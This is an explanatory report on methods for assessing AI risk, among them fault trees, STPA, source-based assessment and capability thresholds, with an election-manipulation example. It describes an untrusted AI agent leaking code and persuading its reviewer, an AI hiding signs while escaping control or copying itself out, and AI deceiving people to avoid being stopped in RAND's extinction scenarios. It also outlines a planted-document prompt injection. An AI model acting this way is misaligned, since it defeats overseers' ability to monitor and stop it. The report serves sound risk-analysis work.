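| Step 1 | The AI model runs thousands of accounts that pose as ordinary people | The platform checks new accounts |
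| Step 2 | The accounts start private conversations with undecided voters | Voters report accounts that seem fake |
| Step 3 | The accounts bring up the election and adapt their arguments to each voter | The model's developer detects the pattern and cuts off access |
| Step 4 | Some voters change their vote or stay at home | Journalists or the election authority expose the campaign in time |
| Harm | The candidate whom the foreign government backs wins because of the campaign | Hardly anything: a recount would only confirm votes that people really cast |

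The assessor writes a similar chain for each of the other scenarios and compares the chains. All three scenarios require an AI model that will produce the material, a close race, and voters who do not learn the truth in time. Private persuasion and false instructions also require many accounts or messages and a way to choose whom to contact, but a fake recording may need only one account. A quick, trusted way for the election authority to correct false claims would therefore help in all three, but stricter checks on new accounts would do little against the recording.

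A mistake about a shared step also affects every scenario that includes it. If the assessor wrongly believes that AI models will refuse to produce campaign material, all three chains will look safer than they are.

### Grading the evidence and recording what is missing

The assessor then grades the evidence for each step. On a simple scale, a step is *observed* if it has happened outside a laboratory, *tested* if researchers have produced it in an experiment, and *argued* if only reasoning supports it.

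Platforms have removed many networks of fake accounts that discussed politics, so the step of running such accounts counts as observed, although people did much of the work in earlier networks. If an AI model changed volunteers' opinions in an experiment, persuasion would count as tested, but the experiment would not show how those volunteers vote several weeks later. The final step, a changed national result, would still be supported only by argument unless investigators found evidence of it in a real election.

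A low grade means that little is known about a step, but the step may still be quite likely. The whole scenario should be graded no higher than its lowest-graded necessary step, because the harm cannot happen without that step.

Finally, the assessor records the analysis's assumptions and omissions. The election scenarios might assume that platforms keep their present moderation staff and that no rival campaign cancels out the effect. The omissions would include false claims about the vote count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, recommends that companies also publish the risk models they considered but did not prioritize. Outsiders could then challenge the choice of risk models as well as the analysis.

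### Four ways to analyze a scenario

Safety engineers have several techniques for analyzing scenarios, and each of them suits a different question.

| Technique | Starting point | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The harm | Which combinations of events would be enough to cause it? |
| Event tree | The first event | What could happen next, depending on which safeguards work? |
| Bow-tie diagram | A critical event in the middle of the chain | Which safeguards could prevent that event, and which could limit the damage afterwards? |
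| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The people and systems that are supposed to keep things safe | How could their actions, or failure to act, lead to harm? |

#### Fault trees

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting with the harm and working backwards to its causes. Logic gates connect the causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A small tree for the election, assuming a close race, could use five events:

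- $O$: the attacker runs a freely downloadable AI model without safeguards.
- $J$: the attacker gets around the safeguards on a company's AI service.
- $P$: AI-run accounts win over enough voters in encrypted private chats.
- $R$: public posts spread widely enough to win over enough voters if they stay online.
- $D$: the platform does not remove those posts in time.

The attacker needs a model from one of two sources and has two ways to reach voters. With $\land$ for AND and $\lor$ for OR, the harm $H$ is

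$$H = (O \lor J) \land \big(P \lor (R \land D)\big)$$

Multiplying this out, as in ordinary algebra, gives

$$H = (O \land P) \lor (J \land P) \lor (O \land R \land D) \lor (J \land R \land D)$$

Each of the four terms is a minimal cut set, a group of events that together cause the harm but would not if any one of them were missing. The events $O$, $P$ and $R$ together would also cause it, but they are not a minimal cut set because $O$ and $P$ are enough on their own.

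The analyst needed no probabilities to reach this result, and it already helps in choosing safeguards. Removing public posts faster would block the last two sets but leave both private-chat routes open. A company that perfected the safeguards on its own service would block $J$, but an attacker could still download another model. To block every route in the tree, defenders would have to prevent both $O$ and $J$, or prevent $P$ together with either $R$ or $D$.

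A shorter set is not necessarily more likely, since two rare events may happen together less often than three common ones. The minimal sets also depend on where the analyst puts the gates. Touzet and colleagues sketch an election fault tree that links convincing fake media AND failed human oversight OR targeted delivery OR amplification by algorithms, without brackets. If AND comes first, as is usual in logic, targeted delivery alone would destabilize the election, even without any fake media. If the attacker instead needs fake media, failed oversight and one of the two means of distribution, every minimal set has three events.

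Analysts have also used fault trees for much more speculative harms. In a 2017 paper cited by Touzet and colleagues, Barrett and Baum used one to map the main routes to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They did not quantify the risk, but they regarded the tree as a foundation for doing so later.

#### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree goes forwards from the first event through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the election example, it could begin when AI-run accounts start contacting voters. Does the model's developer detect them and cut off access? Does the platform remove the accounts? Does anyone expose the campaign before the vote? These three questions give up to eight paths.

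Some paths end in partial harm. For example, if the platform removes the accounts after a month, the campaign may have influenced voters in one region but not the national result. Such outcomes are easier to find with an event tree than with a fault tree, which includes only the routes to one harm. Engineers often use the two together, drawing a fault tree for each safeguard in the event tree to show how it could fail.

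A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of a critical event, such as "AI-run accounts are in regular contact with a large number of undecided voters". The causes are on the left, along with safeguards that could prevent the event, such as account checks and limits on access to the AI model. The consequences are on the right, along with safeguards that could reduce the damage, such as removing the accounts or warning the public.

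After polling day, the right-hand side of the election bow-tie is almost empty, because defenders have few ways to undo votes already cast. The diagram can also make a set of safeguards look stronger than it is. If the platform and the AI developer rely on the same software to detect fake accounts, a single flaw could defeat both safeguards.

#### STPA

In STPA, the analyst treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst draws a diagram of the people, teams and machines that give instructions, the processes they are meant to control, and the feedback they receive. For each instruction, or "control action", such as an order to shut a system down, the analyst considers whether it could lead to harm if it is not given, is given when it is dangerous or wrong, is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or is kept in force for too long or too short a time.

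For example, a platform's safety team can order the removal of AI-run accounts. The team might never give the order because nobody reports the accounts. It might remove real activists by mistake, which could itself affect the election. It might act a day after the vote, or lift its restrictions too early so that the accounts return. Each of these can happen without any component breaking. The analyst then looks for the reasons behind each one, such as too few staff who speak the local language or a manager who is afraid of appearing partisan.

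### Mylius's STPA study

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the technique to a scenario from another team's paper, in which an AI company uses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks itself) for its own research. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, which might send confidential code outside the company. Its safeguards include other AI models that monitor the agent, human reviewers and a team with the authority to shut the agent down.

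Mylius listed six losses that the company would want to avoid, from stolen intellectual property to legal trouble, and drew on an existing analysis that identified 18 hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. He focused on one loss and one hazard, mapped who controls what, and listed unsafe control actions. He then chose four of these actions and worked out a possible explanation for each.

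The explanations involved technical, human, organizational and operational causes. In one, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company is under pressure to finish its research, and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. This can happen only if the agent has a way to influence the reviewer and the reviewer can be persuaded, so an analyst who examined the software and the staff separately might miss it.

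Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss. His study makes this plausible but does not measure it. No second team analyzed the same company without STPA, and the paper he took the scenario from did not claim to cover everything. The company was hypothetical, and Mylius chose the four unsafe actions to illustrate different kinds of cause, not because they were the most important. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems.

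Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial suggests that STPA can take modest effort, although an unreliable online service is a different problem from an untrustworthy AI agent.

Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small trial. One or two people would learn the technique in a few weeks, apply it to a single threat, and compare their findings with the risks that the company's existing methods had identified. His own study lacks this comparison. The company would also record the cost and any serious scenarios it had previously missed.

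### From scenarios to tiers

A developer still has to make a decision after the analysis. Touzet and colleagues warn that scenarios cannot support real trade-offs without estimates of their likelihood and severity, though they accept qualitative estimates. Caputo and colleagues use tiers for this purpose. The highest tier means that a chosen scenario happens in full, and lower tiers can mean that only part of its harm occurs.

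Caputo and colleagues do not say whether an assessor should go by the harm a system has already caused or the harm it could cause. Observed harm cannot be enough, because they want developers to classify systems several times, starting before training, when a system has not yet caused any. The table applies the rule to the election using each kind of harm. It uses their suggested names for four tiers, but the contents are only an illustration.

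| Tier | Signs in the real world | What would put an unreleased AI model in this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | AI-run accounts contact voters, but few reply and the platform soon removes the accounts | The model is unpersuasive in tests, or proven safeguards stop the campaign at the first step |
| Risky | Thousands of real voters repeat the campaign's claims, with no measurable effect on voting | The model can complete the early steps, but several proven safeguards remain |
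| Dangerous | The campaign measurably changes votes or turnout in one region | The model is persuasive in realistic trials, and only one proven safeguard remains |
| Unacceptable | The campaign changes who wins the national election | The model could support the whole chain, and no proven safeguard would stop it |

The signs in the middle column are useful only if someone looks for them. Investigators could track how many accounts the platforms remove, how often genuine users repeat a phrase that began with fake accounts, and whether voting in heavily targeted areas differs from voting in similar areas elsewhere. Campaigns in encrypted chats would leave far fewer signs, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that a model belongs in a low tier.

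Tiers based on observed harm work best when damage builds up gradually, as Caputo and colleagues expect with cyber attacks, but they can fail badly when damage comes suddenly. Suppose one candidate leads by 51% to 49%. If a campaign persuades 0.9% of all voters to switch sides, the leader still wins by 0.2 points, and the public may notice nothing. If it persuades 1.1%, the other candidate wins by 0.2 points. A small increase in persuasion moves the observed outcome from one of the lower tiers to the highest. The fake recording gives even less warning, because the whole attack happens within two days.

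For loss of control, the first unmistakable sign could be the disaster itself. An AI system preparing to escape its developers' control might also hide any partial signs that came earlier. If developers waited for these signs before moving the system out of the lowest tier, it would be too late to do anything.

Counting the completed steps and remaining safeguards instead of the damage, as in the last column of the table, reduces this problem. Near misses can also help. An AI system that tries to copy itself to an outside computer, and fails only because someone happened to disconnect it, has done no damage but has completed most of a dangerous chain. The assessor could also count a safeguard only after testing it against a determined attacker, much as makers of medical devices assume their software will fail.

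This approach still requires the assessor to know the chain of steps that leads to a harm. If the harm could happen through an unknown chain, nobody can count how many steps remain.

### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which used scenarios to study a harm with no precedent. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Forecasters have often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0% and 10%. Vermeer's team doubted that such predictions were much use for making policy or reducing the risk.

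The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They considered only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold that followed. Diseases were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover, so AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could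 wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether AI was likely to cause extinction this way.

The third scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but large quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat, though its authors were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

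The study's most useful result may be the requirements that all three scenarios shared. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep operating after the people who maintain it had died. In a fault tree, these four requirements would sit under an AND gate. Developers and governments could watch for each of them without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

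*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, criticizes RAND for not explaining why a highly capable AI would limit itself to these three methods. It also argues that an AI could first take control of society and cause extinction later by any means, so it would not need to kill everyone directly. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender.

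A reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, and that critics should describe a concrete alternative. The limited scope is a fair defence of the study but not of a general conclusion that extinction would be very hard to achieve. No number of failed scenarios can prove RAND's hypothesis, because the next scenario might succeed, and one sound scenario is enough to disprove it.

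The Observatory's route to extinction also changes when one of the four requirements could be met. An AI system that had taken control of society would still need the objective and the ability to survive without people, but it could gain control of the physical systems after its takeover, by giving orders to the people who run them. Anyone relying on that control as an early warning could then notice it too late.

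Some of RAND's recommendations depend more on the scenarios than others. Reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving pandemic detection would make the scenarios harder to carry out, whatever their probability. Vermeer also argued against halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Weighing those benefits against the risk requires more than the scenarios.

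### How many scenarios are enough?

RAND used three scenarios and SaferAI used nine for cyber attacks, but no formula gives the right number. An assessor could keep adding scenarios until another one reveals no new step, safeguard or minimal cut set. In the election example, a fourth scenario in which a different foreign government uses the same method would add almost nothing, but one in which an AI campaign targets the officials who count the votes would add several new steps.

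This rule shows when a team has run out of ideas, which is different from having covered the risk. A second team can help to estimate the gap. Suppose that two teams work separately, that one finds 12 scenarios and the other finds 10, and that six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios there are, the total would be

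$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the teams have found 16 different scenarios, so about four would be missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Specialists who have read the same papers tend to think of the same scenarios, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing scenarios too low. A scenario that nobody could imagine would not affect the calculation.

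Combinations of scenarios make the problem larger, because two scenarios that each leave some people alive might together leave none. RAND researchers noted, for example, that a disease might not have to kill almost everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors. The number of pairs grows from three with three scenarios to 190 with 20, and few teams could examine them all.

Analysts cannot objectively test whether their scenarios are complete, because they have no independent list of everything that could happen to compare them with. Each technique can be thorough only within limits the analyst has chosen. The 27 combinations in the election example cover every case that fits its three features, but another feature, such as timing, would add more. A fault tree covers a single harm. In STPA, the analyst checks every control action in the diagram for the same kinds of failure, but misses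 those of any person or system left out of the diagram. Mylius argues that without a systematic method nobody can be highly confident of having found every significant risk. A systematic method makes gaps easier to find, but it cannot show that none remain.

In a late 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Jan and Charbel wrote that published risk models covered only a tiny part of the threats from the most advanced AI systems. Many risks that people had discussed for years had no rigorous model. For those risks, publishing a first scenario with its assumptions written down would give critics something specific to correct.

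## How does source-based modelling work?

A source-based assessment starts with the AI system and works towards harm. The assessor lists what the system can do, what it tends to do and what its tools and setting allow, then traces how each could cause damage. The election analysis in the previous section started with the harm and worked back to its possible causes. An assessor who starts with a model's ability to persuade people may also arrive at a changed election result, but may find harms unrelated to elections as well.

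### A list of sources

One starting point is the list of 37 risk sources in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from such models, and its definition of a risk source closely follows ISO's.

| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
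| Capabilities (14) | Carrying out cyber attacks; helping people to acquire chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; seriously and persistently infringing fundamental rights; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; learning new tasks; planning or forecasting over long periods; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it; evading human oversight; copying, improving or modifying itself; automating AI research; handling text, images, sound and video; using tools and computers; controlling physical systems |
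| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities in harmful ways; making up information or obscuring its origin; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; pursuing goals, resisting changes to them or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; ability to run at large scale; the way the developer releases the model; level of human oversight; safeguards that attackers can remove; exposure to theft or leaks; weak security of the infrastructure; number of users; balance between attack and defence, including how many malicious actors there are; vulnerability of the people or environment affected; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI systems; use for unsuitable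 purposes |

The drafters call the list non-exhaustive, and it also mixes different kinds of entries. Infringing fundamental rights is a harm rather than an ability, so a tester would not know what to test. Several entries in the last row, such as the number of malicious actors and the vulnerability of a society, describe the world around the model rather than the model itself, and they can change while the model stays the same.

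### From a list to an assessment

Assessors need to trace how a source could lead to a harm, and a list of sources doesn't show them how. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, sets out the fullest published procedure for doing this. The procedure adapts the methods that nuclear engineers use to trace accidents, and assessors carry it out in a spreadsheet workbook. Wisakanto also signed the Oxford memo.

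It divides an AI system and its surroundings into four categories of "aspects":

- capabilities, such as reasoning or planning;
- domain knowledge, such as what the model knows about biology, hacking or human psychology;
- affordances, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the parts of the world that could suffer, from a person's privacy to a country's institutions.

Risks start in the first three categories and lead to harm in the impact domains. Knowledge has its own category because a model can reason well but know too little chemistry to be dangerous, or know enough chemistry but reason too poorly. Each category branches into narrower groups and finally into individual hazards. The workbook's hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add those that apply to the system they are assessing.

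Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

#### Finding the hazards

Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and look for harms that become possible. They can do this with an impact domain too. For example, if the public becomes worse at checking facts, an existing model could mislead more people without having improved.

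They also look for two kinds of hazard. Competence hazards arise when the system succeeds at something harmful, such as inventing an effective new scam, while incompetence hazards arise when it fails at something people rely on it for, such as mismanaging a financial market because it misunderstands cause and effect. Standard tests of accuracy and reliability catch many incompetence hazards, but competence hazards are harder to find because the system may pass every test. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms.

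The two can also combine. A system that plans very well but has a poor understanding of its plans' side effects could carry out a harmful plan efficiently, so in deeper versions of the assessment, assessors examine pairs of aspects. For example, hacking knowledge and access to a company's network may each be a modest concern alone, but a system with both could break in.

#### Tracing forwards and backwards

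Suppose an AI office assistant can add outside documents to the collection it consults when answering questions. An assessor tracing forwards from this ability would see that an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions. The assistant could store the document, retrieve it weeks later for a routine question, follow the instructions and send confidential data to the attacker. An assessor tracing backwards would start with the leak and work out what could have caused it. They might also find causes that the forward trace would miss, such as a bribed employee or a stolen password.

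The workbook lists ways harm can spread or grow between steps. One is correlation, in which many organizations rely on similar models and so make the same mistake. If several hospitals use models that misdiagnose the same group of patients, small errors add up to a public health problem. The list helps with diffuse risks that are hard to write as a single story with a first event.

#### Severity and likelihood bands

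The assessor then assigns each scenario one of six severity levels, which the workbook defines by deaths, financial losses, lost jobs and several kinds of social and environmental damage.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
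| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since one death corresponds to $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5. The jobs scale has a similar error, because level 4 begins at 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 begins at 15,000.

Political harms are hard to place on this scale. Wisakanto and colleagues give Brexit and the Iraq War as examples of level 4, but many people who voted for Brexit would surely dispute its rating.

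There are nine levels of likelihood. Most are ten times as wide as they are deep, so to speak: level 8 means a chance above 1 in 10, level 7 a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, which leaves a gap between levels 0 and 1. To choose a level, the assessor estimates the steps separately and combines them:

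$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

This method starts from sources but still uses probabilities, and the errors in its steps multiply just as they do in SaferAI's models. The result is less precise because the assessor only has to choose a band.

A final table turns each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The developer in an earlier section estimated a likelihood between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, a range that covers four likelihood bands. If the harm has severity level 4, the risk level could be 4, 5 or 6. If it has severity level 6, the level for the worst harms, the risk level is 7 or 8, so a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about likelihood changes the result by at most one level.

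That stability comes from how the table is built, not from better knowledge of the risk. Risks at the same level can also differ greatly. Risk level 7 covers both a 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths (70 expected deaths) and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths (5,000 expected deaths).

#### Recording uncertainty

For every scenario, assessors must write down:

- the source and the main steps;
- their assumptions, with reasons;
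- the quality of the evidence;
- known uncertainties and possible biases;
- how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

Team members first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates. They don't have to agree, and the team then records the highest estimate that still seems well justified. Similarly, the team gives each group of aspects the level of its worst scenario rather than an average.

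These rules guard against underestimating a risk, but they make overestimating it more likely. If each of five assessors independently has a 10% chance of rating a scenario too high, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. That mistake becomes the team's result unless the discussion corrects it. A larger team or a longer list of scenarios will therefore tend to produce a higher score for the same system.

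#### The report card

The workbook collects the results in a report card, which lists the system, its version, the assessors, the access they had and the assumptions they made. The card then gives a risk level for each group of aspects and the highest level overall. Assessors can also sort the scenarios by six kinds of damage to society: damage to social trust, the economy, infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. A separate log records the reasoning behind every score, so readers who doubt a score can find the assumption that produced it.

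#### Has anyone tested it?

When the paper appeared, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user trials. Specialists in other high-risk fields had reviewed earlier drafts. They liked how it breaks scenarios down and traces them in both directions, and they asked for practice exercises so that assessors could calibrate their judgement beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how consistent assessments are, and accept that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. Until two teams have scored the same system separately, nobody can tell whether one team's 6 is a higher risk than another's 5.

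A full assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, and often access to details that companies keep secret.

### Capability thresholds

The simplest source-based methods, such as capability thresholds, examine only one kind of risk source. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, above which a developer must add safeguards before going ahead. The assessor tests the model and compares the result with the threshold, without having to estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

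Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared this with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model. A developer knows that figure early and precisely, but it is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. It is the best of the three in theory, because harm is what people care about, but they considered risk estimates "highly unreliable".

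Their solution was to apply the risk threshold one step earlier. Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyber attack by more than one percentage point, and a risk model gives the following figures, which are invented.

| Share of a hacking test that the AI model solves | Increase in the yearly chance of the attack |
|---|---|
| 40% | a third of a point |
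| 60% | 1 point |
| 80% | 3 points |

The regulator would set the capability threshold at 60%. Developers would then only need to run the test to get a clear answer.

The threshold is still uncertain, however. If the risk model could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. An AI model that scores 55% would pass the 60% threshold, and nobody reading the result would see how uncertain that threshold was. But someone can make this uncertain judgement in advance, when no finished product is waiting for release, and explain it in public. A regulator worried about error could set the threshold at 40%.

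Koessler and colleagues argued that risk estimates should inform the choice of capability threshold, and may also inform individual release decisions, but should not determine either alone. They pointed out that estimates are unreliable and that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low ones. Choosing the limit also means weighing harms against benefits, which they thought regulators had more legitimacy to do than companies. But they thought an agreed limit could stop a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. They expected estimates to play a larger part if they became more reliable.

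A year later, Schuett was among those who signed the Oxford memo, which gives estimates a more direct role, as the basis for risk tiers wherever a harm can be quantified. The European Commission stayed closer to the 2024 position. Developers who follow its code define their tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates. They can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SaferAI's later cyber estimates have not settled how much to rely on such numbers, because the researchers who made them advise against using them for decisions.

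### The election from the source side

In the previous section's example of harmful manipulation, a foreign government used AI-run accounts to befriend undecided voters. A source-based assessor would ignore the government for the moment and examine the AI's ability to persuade, for which there is now strong experimental evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The second experiment gave some of the human persuaders extra coaching.

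| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the two experiments did better than the AI did on average.

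For a risk assessor, the most useful result is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of human length at human speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The lead depended on an affordance, the freedom to deliver a lot of information quickly, which the limits removed without changing the model's skill.

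#### What the scenario missed

The accounts in the private persuasion scenario pose as ordinary people, so sending 300 well-informed words within a second would look suspicious. They would have to write like people, and would lose their lead over the best human persuaders. They would still be formidable, because AI could supply the skill of an elite debater at any scale. Suppose the campaign needs a million conversations of 14 minutes each. About 420 people could hold them in ten weeks, working eight hours every day, one conversation at a time. A government could hire that many people, but not that many elite debaters.

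Nobody has to hide the speed of a chatbot that people know is an AI. Starting from the source, the assessor therefore finds a chain that was not in any of the three election scenarios. Millions of voters ask a popular chatbot about the candidates, and its answers favour one of them. Its owner might have arranged this, an employee might have changed its instructions, or the bias might have come from its training without anyone intending it. Checks on new accounts would hinder the original campaign but would have no effect here, because there would be no fake accounts, and perhaps no attacker to find either. Regular tests of whether the chatbot treats candidates evenly would help, but the original scenario would not have led the assessor to consider them.

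The same ability could also cause harm outside elections. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so a fraudster could use it to collect for a fake charity. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned AI system could win over the people whose job is to check it. An analysis that starts from a changed election result would miss both of these risks.

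#### What the source missed

A persuasion score would not have revealed the other two election scenarios, because neither requires the model to win an argument. A fake recording depends on imitating a voice, and false polling dates depend on plausible text and a list of the rival's supporters. The assessor would find these scenarios by examining other capabilities, but only if those capabilities are on the assessor's list and someone thinks to connect them with an election.

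The score also leaves out most of what determines whether persuasion changes the winner. The participants rated policies immediately after a conversation they had agreed to have. Voters may hold firmer views about candidates, may not reply to a stranger, and will hear from the other side before polling day. The experiment also does not show whether the share of conversations that change a vote is closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. If ten million people vote and the leader is ahead by 51% to 49%, just over 100,000 of the leader's voters would have to switch sides. That would take about a million conversations at the first rate, but at the second the campaign would have to talk to practically everyone.

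In the previous section's terms, persuasion is now *tested*, but a changed national result is still only *argued*. The scenario shows this gap because it includes the steps after persuasion. It also includes the close race and the election authority's power to correct false claims, neither of which a test of the model could uncover.

### Is a capability a risk?

Harm depends on actors, targets and defences as well as on the source of risk, so source-based modelling can be criticised for assessing the wrong thing. This criticism is largely right about capability thresholds. Two models with the same persuasion score can carry very different risks if one is used by a few vetted researchers and the other by a hundred million people. A threshold can also miss harms that require little capability. For example, a weak chatbot that gives out the wrong polling date would fall below every threshold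 for dangerous capability.

This objection is much less convincing against an assessment that covers all the sources. The European Commission's list includes malicious actors, the number of users, human oversight and the vulnerability of the people affected. Wisakanto and colleagues trace each source to an impact domain, but this produces a scenario, with a first event, conditions and a harm. The two methods differ more in where they start and what they are likely to overlook than in what they produce.

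The objection also leaves out other reasons to examine capabilities. If a harm requires a certain ability, a model that lacks it cannot contribute to that harm, whoever the attackers are and however weak the defences. Showing that a model has the ability proves much less. But tests tend to give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so an assessor can rarely be sure that an ability is missing.

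Developers can also test a model's abilities before release, whereas they have little control over voters, criminals or election officials. Testing matters most for models that anyone can download, because after release the developer cannot limit the length of replies, watch for suspicious use or withdraw access. Any attacker with a computer that can run the model can then use all of its abilities.

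### When does each method fit?

| | Scenario-based | Source-based |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A harm or first event | A property of the system or its setting |
| Most useful for | Finding which safeguards would break a particular chain | Finding harms that nobody has listed |
| What it tends to miss | Other harms from the same source | Conditions and defences outside the system |
| Evidence it needs | Knowledge of attackers, victims and institutions | Tests of the system and facts about its release |
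| When it must be redone | When attackers or defences change | When the system, its tools or its access change |

Scenarios fit best when people already agree on the harm and several organizations share the job of preventing it. For example, an election authority has to know what to do in the two days after a fake recording appears, and a list of a model's abilities would not help much with that.

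Source-based modelling works best when a developer has a new general-purpose model and does not yet know what people will do with it. It also suits loss-of-control risks, because a developer can test whether a model evades oversight or resists changes to its goals without knowing exactly how an escape would unfold. The results are less informative if the model recognizes the test.

For a decision about a serious harm, an assessor would do well to start with sources, to find chains of events that nobody had thought of, and then use scenarios to see what would have to go wrong in each one. Developers who follow the code of practice already examine the sources of each systemic risk and write scenarios for it. A developer without time to do both in full could reasonably start with the sources and write scenarios only for those that tests show to be strongest, because a scenario about an ability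 the model lacks is wasted effort. Harms like the wrong polling date are an exception, because even a very ordinary model can cause them.

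## How can a risk level be stated clearly without a number?

Caputo and colleagues say risk managers can drop an unusable number only if the replacement method still conveys the risk level clearly. They suggest tier names such as "risky" and "dangerous", but a reader who sees only the name has to guess what it means.

### What a reader needs to know

Suppose an election authority learns that an AI model poses a "moderate risk to elections". Before it can act, it needs answers to eight questions:

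- What is the harm? A changed winner and a loss of public trust call for different precautions.
- Over what period? A risk that is small for one vote may be large over ten years of voting.
- Compared with what? The risk may be higher than it would be without AI, but no higher than with models that anyone can already download.
- What is the evidence?
- How confident are the assessors?
- What did they assume, for example about the platforms' moderation staff?
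- What did they leave out?
- What would change the rating?

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) recommends defining an event precisely before attaching a probability word to it, because readers of a climate forecast about a "large abrupt" change may disagree over what counts as large as well as over how likely it is. Participants in the study took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The events differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation.

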